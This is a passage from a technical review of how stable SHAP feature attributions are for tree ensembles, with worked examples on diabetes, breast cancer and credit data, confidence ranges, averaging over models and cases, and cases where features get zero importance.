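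### Screening a single model

Training even five models may be too expensive, so the researchers also propose a screen that needs only one. It compares the fractions of trees that use each feature, p̂ⱼ and p̂ₖ:

Z = |p̂ⱼ − p̂ₖ| / √{ [p̂ⱼ(1 − p̂ⱼ) + p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ)] / T′ }

T′ is the number of trees, reduced because each boosted tree depends on the ones before it. For 100 trees and a learning rate of 0.1, the researchers estimate T′ at 74. If 60 of the trees use income and 50 use debt ratio, Z is 1.23, which is below 1.96, so the screen flags the pair.

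On the breast cancer data, the screen flagged 49 pairs, 46 of which were unstable, but it missed 73% of the unstable pairs. This is probably because it treats a large difference in use as a sign of a real difference in importance. If one model happens to use income more after training and the next uses debt ratio more, the difference can be large in both, and the screen will not flag the pair in either model.

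The screen's warnings were less reliable on some other datasets. Only 48% of flagged pairs were unstable on a house-price dataset with 76 features, and 67% on a crime dataset with 126. Another table gives 26% instead of 94% for the breast cancer data. The 26% is close to the share of all unstable pairs that the screen flagged, so it may be mislabelled.

The researchers' workflow treats a single model's SHAP ranking as reliable if the screen flags nothing. That isn't justified, because the screen misses 73% of unstable pairs. A flag is a good reason to train more models, but if the order of two features matters, it needs checking even without a flag.

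### Naming a reason when two features tie

A lender has to give reasons for a refusal even when the ranking is unstable. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. They trained 25 models and looked at the 6,602 applicants who were refused. For 43% of them, the main reason depended on which model the lender used. After averaging the models, the researchers report that every applicant had a stable main reason, with income features tied in 12% of cases. But if they made only one average from the 25 models, they had no second average to compare it with. It would be fairer to train another 25 models and check whether their average gives the same reasons.

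The researchers recommend naming tied features together, for example by telling an applicant that her income and debt ratio were jointly the main reasons her application was refused. This works well when a notice can list several reasons. It is also more useful to the applicant than an arbitrary choice between them, provided the model used in her case relied on both features.

A tie under the Z-test also doesn't mean that two features are equally important. In the credit example, the true gap was 0.02, but five models weren't enough to detect it. A feature can also tie with two others that aren't tied with each other. Suppose each gap has a standard error of 0.0125. If income leads debt ratio by 0.02 and debt ratio leads savings by 0.02, both pairs have a Z of 1.6 and count as tied. But income leads savings by 0.04, with a Z of 3.2, so the three features don't form one tied group.

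When the tied features measure nearly the same thing, it often makes sense to report them as one. A doctor doesn't need to know whether perimeter or area contributed more if both describe the size of the cells. The analyst can add the two SHAP values for each patient, and the total should change less between models than either value does. For global importance, the analyst has to add the values before taking absolute values, so that positive and negative credits within the group can cancel.

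Sometimes a person has to choose only one feature, such as a biologist who can afford to test one gene. If the features are tied, she can't base the choice on their ranking, but she can decide by cost or by what other studies have found.

Ties are harder to accept in a discrimination audit, where the question may be whether a lender's model relies more on postcode, which can stand in for race, than on income. Caraker and colleagues conclude that if the two features are correlated and similarly important, an audit of one model is a coin flip. This is true if the auditor wants to know what the lender's training procedure tends to produce. But if one trained model relies on postcode and another doesn't, two auditors who reach opposite conclusions can both be right about the model they examined. A finding that the model in use relies on postcode still matters, even if retraining would have produced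 a model that doesn't.

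## Two patients in a diabetes dataset: ranges in place of single values

Training several models shows which features tend to swap places, but it takes time, and a clinic that has approved one tree may not want to replace it. Zhu and colleagues put a range around each SHAP value using only the existing tree. The range shows how far the value could move if the training data had included a few more patients. They tried this on a public dataset used to predict who has diabetes, which has 768 patients and eight measurements for each, including blood glucose and body mass index (BMI).

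### From a leaf's count to a range

In a classification tree, a leaf's output here is the proportion of its training patients who had diabetes. If 20 of 60 had it, the predicted risk is 20/60, or 0.333. With one more patient, whose diabetes status is unknown, the proportion would be 20/61 (0.328) if that patient did not have diabetes and 21/61 (0.344) if they did.

If n of a leaf's N training rows are positive, adding m unlabelled rows gives a range from

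n / (N + m) to (n + m) / (N + m)

The width of this range is m/(N + m), so small leaves have much wider ranges. One extra row gives a width of 0.016 in a leaf of 60 rows and 0.167 in a leaf of 5.

The Shapley formula only adds, subtracts and averages the tree's outputs. As long as the splits stay the same, each SHAP value is therefore a weighted sum of the leaf outputs:

φᵢ = Σ aᵢₗ wₗ

Here wₗ is the output of leaf l, and aᵢₗ is the weight of that leaf for feature i. The weights depend on the splits, the case and the background data, but not on the leaf outputs. These are the weights for the case (1,1) in the two-feature tree from the first section, with the four combinations equally common in the background:

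| Leaf (A, B) | Output | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.1 | −1/8 | −1/8 |
| (1,0) | 0.3 | 1/8 | −3/8 |
| (0,1) | 0.2 | −3/8 | 1/8 |
| (1,1) | 0.8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Multiplying and adding gives 0.25 for A and 0.20 for B, as before. To find the lowest possible SHAP value, we set leaves with positive weights to the bottom of their ranges and leaves with negative weights to the top. We do the reverse to find the highest.

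### Where the extra rows go

An analyst can choose the number of extra rows, s, but can't know which leaves those rows would have reached. Zhu and colleagues deal with this in two ways.

The worst-case version places the rows one at a time, each in the leaf where it moves the SHAP value furthest. Each additional row in a leaf has less effect than the one before, so this greedy search finds the worst arrangement without trying every one. The method repeats the search for each feature and for each end of the range.

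In the researchers' example, a tree has four leaves and the search places six rows to push one SHAP value as low as possible.

| Leaf | Training rows | Drop with unlimited extra rows | Drop from the first extra row | Rows placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.0098 | 3 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.45 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.0097 | 1 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.0098 | 2 |

Together the six rows lower the SHAP value by 0.0575. Leaf 3 could have at most half the effect of leaf 1, but it still gets a row because it is small.

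The averaged version assigns the rows to leaves at random, for example in proportion to leaf size, and averages over all the arrangements. In this example the drop is 0.0558, barely smaller than without averaging. Only the rows' positions are averaged, and each row still gets the least favourable label. Neither version is a confidence interval, because neither gives a probability that the SHAP value lies inside the range.

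### Reading the two patients

The researchers trained a tree six levels deep on the diabetes data, and it was right for 76% of the test patients. They explained its predictions for two people, with s set to 2. Patient 1 is 21 years old, with a glucose reading of 108 and a BMI of 25.2, and the tree predicted no diabetes. Patient 2 is 51, with a glucose reading of 166 and a BMI of 25.8, and the tree predicted diabetes. The ranges below are for absolute values, since the ranking depends only on size. Pedigree is a score for family history of diabetes.

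| Patient | Feature | SHAP value | Worst-case range | Averaged range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Glucose | −0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 | 0.135 to 0.138 |
| 1 | BMI | −0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 | 0.128 to 0.131 |
| 1 | Age | −0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 | 0.057 to 0.060 |
| 2 | Glucose | +0.357 | 0.334 to 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.359 |
| 2 | Pedigree | +0.108 | 0.099 to 0.114 | 0.107 to 0.109 |
| 2 | BMI | −0.093 | 0.084 to 0.095 | 0.092 to 0.094 |

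For patient 2, the range for glucose does not overlap any other feature's range. Its lowest value is 0.334 and the next feature's highest is 0.114, so glucose ranks first wherever the two extra rows go.

For patient 1, the worst-case ranges for glucose and BMI overlap between 0.133 and 0.135, so either feature could rank first. But even the lowest value for BMI, 0.122, is well above the highest value for age, 0.073. Glucose and BMI therefore form a robust top-two set, meaning that both rank above all the other features. A doctor could tell this patient that glucose and BMI were the two main reasons for the prediction, without saying which mattered more.

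The averaged ranges do separate glucose from BMI for patient 1. For patient 2, pedigree ranks above BMI in both versions, but in the worst case the gap between them is only 0.004, and adding a few more rows might close it.

These conclusions depend on s. The leaf ranges come from the imprecise Dirichlet model, for which the statistician Peter Walley recommended setting s to 1 or 2. Zhu and colleagues also suggest raising s until the top-k sets start to fail, and using the largest value at which the sets still hold as a measure of how much uncertainty the explanations can tolerate.

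Two rows are very few next to the roughly 600 used to train the tree. If adding two patients changes a feature's place in the ranking, its lead is weak. Even a place that doesn't change may be lost with a new training sample.

### Overlapping ranges can hide a clear order

Zhu and colleagues write that either glucose or BMI "may become the most important" for patient 1. The overlap between the two ranges doesn't prove this, because the lowest value for glucose and the highest value for BMI might require the same leaf to have two different outputs.

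The two-feature tree shows how this can happen. Suppose the leaf (1,1) has 5 training rows, 4 of them positive, and the other leaves have 10 rows each. With one extra row, A's SHAP value ranges from 0.200 to 0.263 and B's from 0.150 to 0.213, so the ranges overlap. But A's lowest value and B's highest cannot occur together, because the first requires the leaf (1,1) to output 4/6 and the second requires it to output 5/6.

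Subtracting the two sets of weights removes the problem. The leaf (1,1) has a weight of 3/8 for both features, so it cancels out, as does (0,0), and the difference between A and B is

½ × [f(1,0) − f(0,1)]

With one extra row, this difference lies between 0.014 and 0.082. It is always positive, so A leads B wherever the row goes.

The same greedy search can bound the difference between two SHAP values directly, using the differences between the weights. The researchers recommend this for judging whether a ranking is stable, but leave a detailed study to future work. In their experiments they compared separate ranges, so glucose might lead BMI for patient 1 in every arrangement of the two rows. When two features push the prediction in opposite directions, as pedigree and BMI do for patient 2, the analyst has to bound the sum of their SHAP values instead, because the features are compared by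 the size of those values, ignoring sign.

Separated ranges are therefore enough to establish an order, but overlapping ranges only leave it undecided.

### Comparison with 100 retrained models

To check the ranges against actual retraining, Zhu and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples (random samples of the training rows, drawn with replacement) and trained a new model on each. For every test case, they recorded the gap between each feature's highest and lowest SHAP values across the 100 models. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between these gaps and the widths of the worst-case ranges, and averaged it over the test cases.

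| Dataset | Features | Single trees | Random forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 34 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Mortality | 79 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Changing s to 1 or 3 altered these correlations by at most 0.01. In forests, then, the ranges are a good guide to which of a case's SHAP values will change most after retraining. They are much less informative for single trees, probably because a new sample can change a tree's first split and everything below it. A forest averages over 100 trees with different splits, which evens out many of these changes.

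The correlations don't show whether the ranges are wide enough. Spearman correlation uses only the order of the widths, so it would be the same if every range were ten times too narrow. Testing a simpler predictor, the size of the SHAP value itself, would also help. Large values tend to have wide ranges and to vary more after retraining, so size alone might predict that variation nearly as well.

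### Uncertain predictions have wider ranges

The researchers also compared the widths of the ranges with the confidence of each forest's predictions, which they measured as the gap between the probabilities of the two classes. Less confident predictions had wider ranges on average. The Spearman correlation between confidence and width was −0.74 for diabetes, −0.72 for mortality, −0.65 for ionosphere and −0.46 for breast cancer.

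Leaf size is a likely reason. A tree stops splitting a group when all its members have the same outcome, so confident predictions can come from large leaves. It keeps splitting mixed groups until they are near the minimum size, and small leaves have wide ranges.

Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues found a similar link in an earlier study, *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). They repeatedly trained boosted trees on different subsets of a census dataset to predict income, and called a prediction uncertain if the models disagreed about it unusually strongly. For these predictions, the variance of the TreeSHAP values across models was more than five times as high as for the rest, so the typical spread was a little over twice as large.

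Part of this link is arithmetic. SHAP values add up to the prediction, so if retrained models give different predictions for the same patient, at least some of the SHAP values usually have to differ too. But retrained models can also give the same prediction with different SHAP values, as in the earlier loan example.

Shaikhina and colleagues were worried about analysts who choose between models by their explanations. They describe a data scientist at an insurer who had several random forests that predicted claims with almost equal accuracy. In some, TreeSHAP showed past accidents lowering the predicted risk for certain drivers. She and a colleague found this implausible, so she discarded the models that used driving history. The model she deployed instead rated more new customers as low risk, and she had to withdraw it before anyone could check those ratings against actual claims. The odd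 SHAP values may have reflected uncertainty about customers with no recorded history, a possibility she didn't investigate.

Calculating how much models' predictions disagree takes little compute once the models exist. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that this disagreement correlates strongly with the stability of explanations, and proposes it as a fast substitute for testing each explanation directly. It is safer to treat disagreement as a warning sign than to treat agreement as a guarantee of stable explanations, because models can agree on a prediction while their explanations differ.

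### What a fixed tree leaves out

Zhu and colleagues keep the tree's structure fixed because, in fields such as medicine, people may have put a lot of work into understanding it and would rather not change it unless it predicts badly on new data. The ranges show how far explanations could shift if the clinic updated only the leaf outputs.

But the ranges don't show what would happen if training chose different splits. A feature that the tree never tests has a SHAP value of zero and a range from zero to zero. Suppose a breast cancer tree tests a tumour's perimeter but not its radius. The range for radius has no width, although a retrained tree might use radius instead and give it most of the credit. This may be one reason the correlation for single trees was lowest on the breast cancer data, which has many nearly interchangeable features.

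Using ranges also doesn't remove the trees' splits on noise. In the 50-feature test described earlier, ranking features by the lower ends of their ranges raised the AUC for separating real features from noise only from 0.82 to 0.83.

The method works best for single classification trees. In a forest, an extra patient would reach one leaf in every tree. The search picks the worst leaf in each tree separately, even if no patient could reach all of them because one requires an age above 60 and another an age below 30. The worst-case ranges for forests are therefore at least as wide as an exact calculation would give, and often wider. Boosted trees need a different formula for the leaves, because their leaf outputs are corrections to earlier trees rather than proportions.

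The range matters to someone who treats the explanation as evidence about diabetes, but a patient who only wants to know what this tree did doesn't need it.

### Resampling the trees of one forest

A random forest already contains many different trees, so resampling them is another way to see how explanations vary without retraining. Dubey, Anžel and colleagues (2025), in *UbiQTree*, draw random sets of trees from one trained forest, giving more weight to trees with better out-of-bag accuracy, and compute SHAP values for each set. They then divide the variation into three parts:

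- Aleatoric uncertainty is noise that more data would not remove. They estimate it from the variation within each set.
- Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. They estimate it from the differences between the sets' averages.
- Entanglement is meant to capture the interaction between the other two.

The estimates don't match these names well. All the trees come from one training sample and differ because of random choices during training. The variation within a set therefore doesn't measure noise in patients' outcomes, and the variation between sets doesn't show what a new sample would change. The paper also gives entanglement three different meanings. Its formula defines it as a covariance between two kinds of average, its algorithm uses the covariance between an average and a variance, and its results report a correlation between features' importance and their spread.

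The measurements themselves can still be useful. Dubey and colleagues report the standard deviation of each feature's SHAP values across the sets and its sign stability, the probability that the value keeps the same sign. They applied the method to three medical datasets:

| Prediction | Feature | Standard deviation | Sign stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium hospital stay (3–7 days) | Number of transfers | 0.133 | 73.0% |
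| Medium hospital stay (3–7 days) | Callouts from intensive care | 0.148 | 46.5% |
| Low risk of ovarian cancer | Socioeconomic status | 0.013 | 53.5% |
| Low risk of ovarian cancer | Age | 0.026 | 45.5% |
| Survival with breast cancer | Age | 0.034 | 97.2% |
| Survival with breast cancer | Tumour size | 0.031 | 97.9% |

They suggest retraining a model if the standard deviation is 0.1 or more, and asking an expert to check the explanation if it is between 0.05 and 0.1. By this rule the hospital model needs retraining, even though it was right about 95% of the time. The low-risk explanations for ovarian cancer pass, but their leading features kept the same sign only about half the time. A standard deviation means little unless we compare it with the size of the SHAP value, as the Feature Stability Index does.

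The same problem affects the researchers' main conclusion, that the most important features have the least reliable explanations. Importance and standard deviation correlated at 0.69 to 0.89 in the hospital data and 0.79 in the breast cancer data. But larger values usually have larger standard deviations, and the three most important features in the breast cancer data kept their signs at least 96% of the time. These correlations also make it more likely that size alone would have done well in the bootstrap test by Zhu and colleagues.

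The reported spread depends on a setting called α, which controls how unevenly each draw weights the trees. For the hospital model, α was 0.5 and the forest had 100 trees. If the trees are about equally accurate, the published algorithm puts most of the weight in each draw on one or two trees. Two trees picked at random in proportion to those weights would be the same tree about two-thirds of the time. The spread therefore mostly shows how much individual trees differ. The forest's SHAP values are averages over 100 trees, so a new seed should change them only about a tenth as much as SHAP values differ between individual trees.

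### A steadier replacement for SHAP

Local MDI+, the regression-based method from the section on the Titanic data, instead replaces SHAP values with attributions that change less.

To test its stability, Liang and colleagues trained five forests on each of twelve datasets, changing only the seed. For each case, they listed each forest's top 10% or 20% of features and counted the different features across the five lists. With 50 features, a top-10% list has five entries, so the count would be five if all the lists were identical and 25 if they had nothing in common.

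They compared Local MDI+ with TreeSHAP and with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the outputs for similar cases. Local MDI+ gave the fewest different features on all twelve datasets for the top 20%, and on nearly all for the top 10%.

Most of this advantage came from additions to the basic method. The table shows the average stability ranks from comparing each version with TreeSHAP and LIME, where 1 is the best possible rank and 3 the worst.

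| Version | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 2.75 | 2.67 |
| With out-of-bag rows | 2.18 | 1.73 |
| With out-of-bag rows and the original features | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| Full Local MDI+, with a penalised regression | 1.17 | 1.00 |

The basic method was usually less stable than both TreeSHAP and LIME. Adding the original features to the regression made the explanations much more stable, probably because those features are the same for every seed and so make the five explanations more alike. Some of the stability therefore comes from information outside the trees.

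Local MDI+ also becomes slow for deep trees, because its running time grows exponentially with depth. A simpler way to get steadier TreeSHAP values from a random forest is to grow more trees. The forests in this test had 100 trees each. With 1,000, the variation due to the seed should fall by about two-thirds, and the SHAP values would still explain the forest that makes the predictions.

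## What averaging over a dataset removes, keeps and hides

Adding trees steadies a forest's SHAP values because each value is an average over the trees. Global importance also averages over the cases in a dataset. A feature's mean |SHAP| over 1,000 patients may therefore be far more reliable than its SHAP value for any one of them, depending on how similar the errors for different patients are.

### Separate and shared errors

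Suppose a hospital retrained its model many times. For a given patient and feature, the absolute SHAP value would vary from model to model. The error in one model is the difference between that model's value and the average over all the models. Let each patient's error have variance σ², and let r be the average correlation between two patients' errors.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. With N patients, there are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances that average rσ². Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the average:

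σ² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) r]

The first term in the brackets shrinks as N grows, but the second approaches r. With σ = 0.10, the standard deviation of the average is as follows:

| Patients | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.044 | 0.074 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.032 | 0.071 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.032 | 0.071 |

If the errors are uncorrelated between patients, averaging over 1,000 patients almost eliminates them. If their correlation, r, is 0.5, most of the error remains, and increasing the number of patients from a thousand to a million barely reduces it.

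*Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (O'Connell, 2026) derives the same formula for a forest's predictions, with trees in place of patients. The second term is a "covariance floor" that adding trees cannot remove, because the trees are trained on the same outcomes and tend to make similar splits. The formula also applies to a forest's SHAP values, so adding trees reduces the variation due to the seed but not to the training data.

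Patients' errors are correlated when retraining changes something that affects them all, such as whether the model uses a tumour's radius or its perimeter. Suppose the SHAP value for radius is +0.20 for a patient with a large tumour and −0.20 for a patient with a small one when the model uses radius, and zero for both when it uses perimeter. If half the retrained models are of each kind, the absolute value averages 0.10 for each patient. Any one model's absolute values are then either 0.10 too high for both patients or 0.10 too low for both. The errors have a correlation of 1, so averaging over patients doesn't reduce them.

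Averaging over independently trained models reduces this shared error, because training can favor radius in one model and perimeter in another. With 25 models, the error's standard deviation falls from 0.10 to 0.02. The single-model rankings of the breast cancer features were so unstable because averaging over many patients does not remove an error they all share.

An analyst with SHAP values from several retrained models can estimate r. When N is large, r is roughly the variance of the feature's global importance across models, divided by the variance of its absolute SHAP value across models for each case, averaged over all cases.

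### Absolute values stop noise from cancelling

The formula describes how far an average differs from its long-run value. Noise can also make that long-run value too high, because mean |SHAP| averages absolute values, so positive and negative noise don't cancel out.

Suppose a feature has no relation to the outcome, but the model used it to fit noise, as the Titanic forest did with the passenger ID. Suppose also that its SHAP values are independent across cases and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average absolute value of these values is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times their standard deviation. The table shows each average with its standard deviation.

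| Cases explained | Average signed SHAP value | Average absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 ± 0.005 | 0.040 ± 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0 ± 0.0005 | 0.040 ± 0.0003 |

Explaining more cases only gives a more precise estimate of the useless feature's global importance, 0.040. If a second feature does matter, and raises or lowers every prediction by 0.03, its global importance is 0.030 and it ranks below the useless feature.

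If the real feature's SHAP values had the same amount of noise, its importance would be 0.047 and it would rank first. The order is wrong because one feature's SHAP values are noisier than the other's. Trees often produce this imbalance when one feature has many more distinct values than another.

*Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection* (2021) reports a simulation with a similar result. Three of the six features were unrelated to the outcome, but SHAP values for XGBoost models gave them importance, even with 5,000 rows. When the researchers doubled the standard deviation of the noise in the outcome, these three features scored about as high as two of the features that were related to it.

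Some researchers average the squared values instead, as in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019). This also keeps the noise, and in the example the useless feature would score 0.0025 and the real one 0.0009.

But with squares, the noise is simple to remove. If two models have independent errors, the analyst can multiply each case's SHAP value from one model by its value from the other, then average the products. The useless feature's products average zero, while the real feature's still average 0.0009.

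Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, aim to estimate the mean |SHAP| of the true relationship between the features and the average outcome. This mean is zero for a useless feature. Averaging the absolute SHAP values of an ordinary trained model gives a biased estimate of it, and the bias shrinks too slowly for the usual confidence intervals to be valid.

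The standard corrections need a smooth function, but the absolute value has a corner at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace |u| with |u| tanh(β|u|), which is smooth at zero and almost equal to |u| elsewhere. They increase β as the sample grows, so the difference disappears. They also add terms that correct for errors in the estimated SHAP values and in the model of the outcome.

The method gives confidence intervals that are valid in large samples if its assumptions hold. For a completely useless feature, the estimated variance also goes to zero, so the method uses a minimum to keep the interval from becoming too narrow. It takes much more work than averaging TreeSHAP output, partly because it requires estimating how the features depend on one another.

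### Average the models first

A simpler way to reduce the noise is to retrain the model and average the SHAP values across the trained models before taking absolute values. If one model gives a passenger's ID a SHAP value of +0.05 and another gives it −0.05, averaging first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 0.05.

The table applies both orders to the useless feature and the real one from the previous example.

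| Calculation | Useless feature | Real feature |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| 25 models, absolute values first | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| 25 models, averaged first, independent errors | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| 25 models, averaged first, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.030 |

Averaging the SHAP values from 25 independent models divides the standard deviation of the noise by five, from 0.05 to 0.01, and lowers the average absolute value from 0.040 to 0.008. If the absolute values are taken before averaging across models, the average stays at about 0.040 however many models are used.

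The version of DASH in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* averages signed values, so it can reduce this noise. The version that Caraker and colleagues define in the companion paper takes absolute values before averaging, so it can make the order of radius and perimeter more stable but can't shrink the importance of a noise feature.

Taking absolute values before averaging is reasonable for a bank that wants to know how heavily its models typically use a feature, whether or not they use it consistently. For a biologist looking for real effects, it's better to average the signed values first, so that effects the models disagree on can cancel.

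The last row of the table matters for the biologist because models trained on the same data with different seeds don't have independent errors. A chance pattern in the Titanic passenger list can cause similar errors in every forest trained on it. With a correlation of 0.5 between models, the useless feature's score can't fall below 0.028, however many models the biologist trains. Training each model on a different resample of the rows helps only partly, because every resample comes from the same original sample.

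An experiment in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* separates the two sources of variation by combining seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds, for 49 runs per method. Features within each group had a correlation of 0.9. The table divides the variation in global importance, measured as sums of squares, by source.

| Source of variation | Single tuned model | DASH |
|---|---|---|
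| Dataset | 0.588 (38%) | 0.405 (74%) |
| Model seed | 0.636 (41%) | 0.089 (16%) |
| Remainder | 0.341 (22%) | 0.056 (10%) |

Averaging cut the variation due to the model seed by 86%. The researchers report a 60% reduction, which is the fall in that variation's share of the total. The variation due to the dataset fell by only 31% and made up most of the remaining variation. A ranking that hardly changes under new seeds could therefore still change with a new sample of patients.

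### Unstable globally, stable locally

Caraker and colleagues say that if a global ranking is unstable when the model is retrained, the rankings for single predictions must on average be at least as unstable. If they were right, a lender could test the global ranking and treat any instability as a warning about individual explanations.

Caraker and colleagues begin their argument with the fact that the variance of an average can't exceed the average variance. They state this under an independence assumption, but it holds without one. When every case has the same variance, it follows from the formula above because r is at most 1. It also holds when the variances differ.

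They argue that the flip rate depends on σ/Δ, where Δ is the gap between two features and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. They say averaging reduces σ "without changing Δ". But averaging can also shrink Δ, because the global gap is the average of the gaps for individual cases, which can have opposite signs and cancel.

| Cases | Attribution of A | Attribution of B | Leading feature |
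|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.5 | 0.1 | A |
| Second half | 0.1 | 0.5 | B |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | Tie |

If a new seed raises A's attribution by 0.01 in every case, A ranks first globally. If another seed lowers it by 0.01 in every case, B ranks first. Neither shift changes the order in any single case, because A and B differ by 0.4 there. The global ranking can therefore flip half the time while every local ranking stays the same.

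The remark is true when all the cases have a similar gap in the same direction. The next table shows the chance that retraining reverses the order of two features, for 1,000 cases with normally distributed errors in the gaps.

| Gaps between the two features | Errors in the gaps | Global order reversed | Local order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 in every case | Standard deviation 0.10, uncorrelated | Almost never | 31% |
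| 0.05 in every case | Standard deviation 0.10, correlation 0.5 | 24% | 31% |
| +0.4 in half the cases, −0.4 in the rest | Standard deviation 0.01, the same error in every case | 50% | Almost never |

For the last row, where the global gap is zero, "reversed" means that the sign of the gap differs from its sign in a given earlier model.

The situation in the first row is more dangerous for a lender, because the global ranking looks completely reliable but almost a third of applicants would see the two features in the wrong order. Caraker and colleagues describe their global Z-test as a conservative screen for local instability, but this pair would pass it. To check one applicant's explanation, the lender should compare the two features' SHAP values for that applicant across the retrained models.

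### Subgroups behind an average

The tie at 0.3 in the earlier example is misleading even if it is perfectly stable. It suggests that A and B matter equally, but each matters a lot in half of the cases and little in the other half. The bar chart would look the same if both features had attributions of 0.3 in every case.

An average also combines how large an effect is and how common it is into one number. A feature with an attribution of 0.30 for one patient in 100 and zero for the rest has a global importance of 0.003, the same as a feature with an attribution of 0.003 for everyone. Lundberg and colleagues address this with summary plots that show every case as a dot, so rare large effects form a long tail. In their mortality data, these tails always pointed towards higher risk, meaning that an abnormal test result could greatly raise a person's predicted risk but no rare result lowered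 it as much.

They also grouped people by their SHAP values rather than by the features themselves. This puts people together if the model gives them similar risks for similar reasons, and avoids comparing years of age with kilograms of weight. The groups may change after retraining, though, if the new model replaces one correlated feature with another.

Reporting importance separately for each subgroup is a simple improvement, and it may lose little precision. With σ = 0.10 and uncorrelated errors, going from 1,000 patients to a subgroup of 50 raises the standard deviation of the average from 0.003 to 0.014. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 0.071 for both group sizes, because averaging over the extra patients removes little additional error.

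*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) defines a version of Shapley importance for subgroups, based on how much each feature improves predictions. The smallest subgroup is one person, but valid statistical inference at that level "appears difficult, if not impossible", according to the paper.

Even a single SHAP value can mix subgroups together, because the calculation fills in unknown features from everyone in the background data. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) studies models that use different features in different regions of the data. Suppose a model uses only feature A for women and only feature B for men, with equal numbers of each and all features independent. Changing B would not alter a woman's prediction, but B can still get a nonzero SHAP value. In half of all feature orderings, B is revealed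 before sex, and the calculation then treats her as a man for half the background rows. Her SHAP value for B is therefore a quarter of the effect that the same value of B would have on a man's prediction.

Amoukou and Brunel call this giving credit to an irrelevant feature. Their objection, like a similar one from Gajewski and colleagues, matters most to someone who wants to know what she could change.

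Amoukou and Brunel build their alternative on LOCO, the retraining measure described earlier. They calculate how much leaving out each feature worsens the prediction for each case, group the cases with similar losses, and give each case its group's average. This keeps differences between subgroups while averaging out some of the noise. But it measures how much each feature helps retrained models predict well, so it doesn't explain how one particular model made its predictions.

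### A feature with zero importance that still matters

Averages can also hide a feature completely. A feature can contribute and still have a Shapley value of zero, because its contributions to different sets of features can cancel (*Null importance*, 2026). In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) found that a mean |SHAP| near zero isn't a safe reason to drop a feature, though analysts often treat it as one.

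Their counterexample has two features, and all the data lie on a ring. The model's output depends on both features, but the first has a SHAP value of zero at every point on the ring. This is possible because the interventional method combines one case's value of the first feature with another case's value of the second. Many of these combinations lie off the ring, where there are no data. The researchers chose the model's outputs there so that the contributions cancel at every point on the ring.

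They used linear programming, which maximises a quantity subject to linear constraints, to find such outputs. SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs, so the constraints could set them to zero on the ring while the program maximised the difference between two outputs.

They also give examples on small grids. The grid below is similar and small enough to check by hand. Features C and D each have three levels. Only the four combinations without brackets occur in the data, and they occur equally often.

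| | D low | D middle | D high |
|---|---|---|---|
| C low | (0.8) | 0.4 | (0.8) |
| C middle | 0.5 | (0.5) | 0.5 |
| C high | (0.2) | 0.6 | (0.2) |

When C is high and D is middle, the prediction is 0.6, compared with a baseline of 0.5. If only C is known, the expected output is an average over the background data, where D is middle half the time and low or high the other half. That is the average of 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, or 0.4, so revealing C first changes the output by −0.1. If only D is known, the expected output is 0.5, so revealing C second changes it by +0.1, which cancels the −0.1.

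| C | D | Prediction | SHAP value of C | SHAP value of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Middle | 0.6 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Low | Middle | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Middle | Low | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | High | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

D has all the global importance and C has none, yet C alone is enough to work out the prediction for every real case. An analyst who dropped C and kept D could no longer tell predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 apart, because D is at its middle level in both.

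### Shuffling the columns

The solution is to also look at SHAP values for combinations that don't occur in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as every combination of the values that the features take separately, here all nine cells of the grid. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout the extended support if and only if the model's output doesn't depend on that feature anywhere in it.

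In the proof, a SHAP value is the difference between two weighted averages of expected outputs, one with the feature known and one with it unknown. The second average can't depend on the feature. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, the two averages are equal, so the first can't depend on the feature either. The hard part is showing that the first averaging step is reversible, so the original model can't depend on the feature. This argument fails on the ring alone, because the averages also involve outputs off the ring, where the SHAP values might not be zero.

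In practice, the analyst shuffles each column separately before computing SHAP values. Each feature keeps its values, but the links between features disappear. The analyst then uses the shuffled rows both as the cases to explain and as the background data. In the grid, C's SHAP value is ±0.2 in the four corner cells, which make up a quarter of the shuffled data on average, so its global importance rises from 0 to 0.05, the same as D's.

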